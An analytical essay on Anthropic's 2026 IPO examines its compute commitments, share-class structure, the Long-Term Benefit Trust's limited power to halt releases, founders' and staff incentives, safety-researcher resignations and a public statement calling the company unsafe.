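The first version of Anthropic's prospectus left the total of its computing commitments blank (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). The company filled it in a week later. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $121.3 billion of that was for Google's cloud.

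The contracts run for roughly two decades and would cost Anthropic about $45 billion a year if it paid for them evenly. Its revenue from July to September was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so the payments would take up two-thirds of its revenue. Anthropic could cover them comfortably if sales keep growing as they have, but much less comfortably if sales fall.

Suppose a company earns $100 and spends $60 of it on computing, then pauses new models and loses 30 percent of its sales to rivals. If it can cut its computing in proportion, it spends $42 and its margin falls by $12, from $40 to $28. If a fixed contract means it must still pay the full $60, its margin falls by $30, to $10.

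Anthropic could keep more freedom by renting computers at short notice, but it told investors that such computing "currently costs significantly more" than long-term contracts. It spent $5.0 billion this way in the third quarter, which helped turn an operating profit into a loss of $567 million. So a company that wants to remain able to stop has to keep paying more for computing than a rival that never expects to stop.

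Other deals add to the pressure. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic's chip rent involves $42 billion of notes from the chipmaker Broadcom. The 9 percent interest on these notes compounds instead of being paid in cash. If the full amount were outstanding, the first year's interest would be about $3.8 billion, and the debt would double in about eight years.

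Anthropic can still afford to pause training for several months, though its commitments make a pause of several years very hard. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). Together with the money from the offering, that would cover more than four years of computing contracts at the average rate, even with no sales. During a pause, the company could also keep selling its existing models and use the idle computers to serve customers.

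Anthropic's employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first trading day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Most of their wealth therefore still depended on the share price. Someone left with $9 million of stock would lose $1.8 million if a pause cut the price by 20 percent. That potential loss could make the arguments against a pause a little more convincing, even to someone who isn't greedy. But the shares jumped when Amodei announced the delay, so investors do not always punish caution. Staff who can sell their shares can also afford to resign, which was much harder for OpenAI's departing employees in 2024.

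### Who can say no

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% together | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
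| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot force Anthropic to go faster. The company warned them that they generally could not change the result of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". The founders' special share disappears only when fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days. So Amodei cannot plausibly say his shareholders would dismiss him for slowing down. Customers, lenders and employees can still pressure him by leaving or refusing new money.

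The trust is the main check on the founders. It can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders control the vote on the other three. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive broke ties under the rules at the time. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but it had not done so.

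It is less clear who could stop a particular release. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the trust can stop company decisions. However, the law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a safety officer normally decide. The trust can replace directors who tolerate a bad decision, but a dangerous model might be released before it does.

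It also needs to recognize the danger. The four trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The company's safety and risk committee consists of two directors, who are the head of the drugmaker Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trustees and committee members may ask excellent questions, but they will probably rely on Anthropic's staff for most of the answers.

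The trust can also be overruled, though outsiders cannot tell exactly how because, as Loops points out, the trust agreement is not public. In June, Fortune (2026) wrote that a supermajority of investors had a "kill switch" over the arrangement, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei for moving too fast, the people best placed to reverse the decision would include thousands of employees whose savings depended on the company. OpenAI's staff brought Altman back in similar circumstances, when much less money was at stake.

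Anthropic's legal form allows its directors to stop developing AI but does not require them to. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors could easily defend accepting a large loss to avoid a catastrophe as consistent with that duty, but they could probably defend continuing too. Under Delaware law, members of the public who benefit from such a company cannot enforce its purpose, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue. Because Anthropic's purpose includes developing AI, a long pause would fit it better than a permanent stop.

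### Money, control and the mission

Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares. At the $70 to $78 per share proposed in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each founder's shares would be worth about $17 billion to $19 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of that equity, which would leave about $3.5 billion. Nobody needs more than that to live well, so the pledge is weak evidence that money does not motivate them, though the evidence becomes stronger as they fulfill it.

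Donors also have reason to want a high share price. If the founders expect their gifts to save lives or pay for safety research, any fall in the price will seem to them to mean fewer lives saved or less research. The same applies to employees, whose donations Anthropic matches, at a cost of $2.0 billion in the third quarter. So planning to give the money away does not remove the incentive to keep building AI, and may make that incentive feel more respectable.

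The founders have been far less willing to give up control. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company's shares, yet they will keep just over half of the general vote, and Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98 percent of their shares without losing that majority. KSL reports that Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They might want this arrangement because they fear that investors would make the company reckless, or because they like being in charge, and the prospectus is not enough to tell which. But if they wanted control only for safety, they could have given the trust the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's safety committee has.

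Anthropic defends making so much money with essentially the same argument it gave in 2023, that revenue pays for safety research at the frontier and for influence over the industry. The company has also put about 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The argument about revenue is coherent, but it sets no limit on growth. More revenue can always buy more safety research and influence, so the company can treat almost any commercial success as progress on its mission. The defense would be easier to accept if Anthropic said how large it needs to be, or what share of its computing goes to safety.

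There is some evidence that Anthropic will lose money over a principle. It refused terms that would have let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated it a national security risk, a designation Anthropic is still fighting in court. A company interested only in money would probably have accepted the terms. But the dispute is about how customers use AI, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would stop building it.

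The prospectus also reveals a conflict of interest that outsiders can track from year to year. Dina reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or terms provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Some violations are surely harmless, and enforcement is difficult. But if Anthropic gets better at detecting violators and their share of revenue does not fall, self-interest will be a likely reason.

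### The September dispute

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) describes a surge of public attention to the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, then gave his personal estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10 percent, but he judged the risk from current models to be low.

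Hubinger's two judgments are compatible if most of the danger comes from models that nobody has built yet. They also help explain why an alignment researcher would stay. If today's models are fairly safe and those of 2030 may not be, his work could matter most in the years between, and Anthropic is one of the few places where he can study each new model as it appears. But the same judgments can also support leaving, because the work done at Anthropic now will produce the models he fears.

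Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that the more senior people at the company worry more. If he is right, this is strong evidence against one form of structural secrecy, in which leaders are calm because bad news never reaches them. At NASA, managers thought the shuttle was far safer than the working engineers did. At Anthropic, by contrast, the people with the most power to act would be the most worried.

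The remark is one insider's impression, and it may have an innocent explanation. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they worried about safety, whereas many later employees joined a famous company with valuable shares. Senior staff may therefore have been more worried from the start, regardless of what they are told now. They could also understand the general danger and still miss a failed test or an unread alert, as OpenAI's leaders did before the Hugging Face breach.

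### Leaving or staying

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit. One argument for leaving is that even researchers who work only on safety help a frontier company, because safer models are easier to sell and a respected safety team attracts recruits and reassures legislators. Another is that employees' judgment may come to favor the company's interests as its shares rise. Neither argument assumes that colleagues have bad intentions. Someone who leaves can criticize the company freely, advise governments or work for an independent evaluator such as METR.

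The main arguments for staying are that insiders have access and that less careful people may replace them if they leave. Insiders can study unreleased models, argue against a launch before it happens and report dangers that no outsider knows about. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's oversight body for a similar reason. But access is valuable only if the company listens, and the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring before the breach say that OpenAI did not.

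Both sides tend to ask what one person's departure would change. It would usually change very little, because a company can easily replace one alignment researcher, though it would struggle to replace a hundred who left together. OpenAI's staff got Altman back by threatening to quit as a group, and employees could use the same threat to demand a slower pace. If they promised to leave together when their company crossed a stated line, they would keep their access until then and have far more influence than people who resign one at a time. They would need to trust one another to follow through, much as companies do in a coordinated slowdown.

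Departures could also shift opinion within a company. This is conjecture, since nobody seems to have published a survey of an AI company's staff before and after a wave of resignations. Suppose 40 of 100 employees think their company should slow down. If 20 of them leave and the company replaces them with people who are happy with its pace, the share falls from 40 to 20 percent without anyone changing their mind. The 20 who remain may speak up less because they have fewer allies, and newcomers may conclude from the quieter discussion that there is little to worry about. This process differs from the one Vaughan found at NASA because a safety standard could weaken without any individual getting used to danger.

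But a resignation can also shock colleagues into taking a danger more seriously, or make it easier for them to say publicly what they already thought. Hubinger gave his estimate the same month Coxon left. If Marks is right about senior staff, there is still worry at the top of the company despite the departures so far.

### The statement before the offering

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited its decision in February to drop its pledge to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), in The Next Web, names the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark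 among the signers. The organizers' newsletter *AISN #86* (November 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so they cannot all have wanted Anthropic to do the same thing. An accelerationist might sign because he dislikes the company's warnings, and a safety researcher because she thinks the company ignores its own warnings. Like the 22-word sentence that the same center organized in 2023, the text was short and its signers disagreed about the remedy.

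The accusation about self-improving AI is well supported. Favaro and Clark wrote in June that such AI might lead to people losing control, and Mowshowitz found in October that it was central to the business plan. Anthropic can concede these facts and still defend its choice by answering that it would rather slow down with everyone else and that stopping alone would only let others take the lead.

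Anthropic had the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index in July, but that grade was only a C+. A company can be the most careful in its industry and still be far too dangerous. Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model 12 days after the statement. It is unclear whether the critics influenced him, but the delay of at least six weeks was part of what the safety researchers among them wanted.
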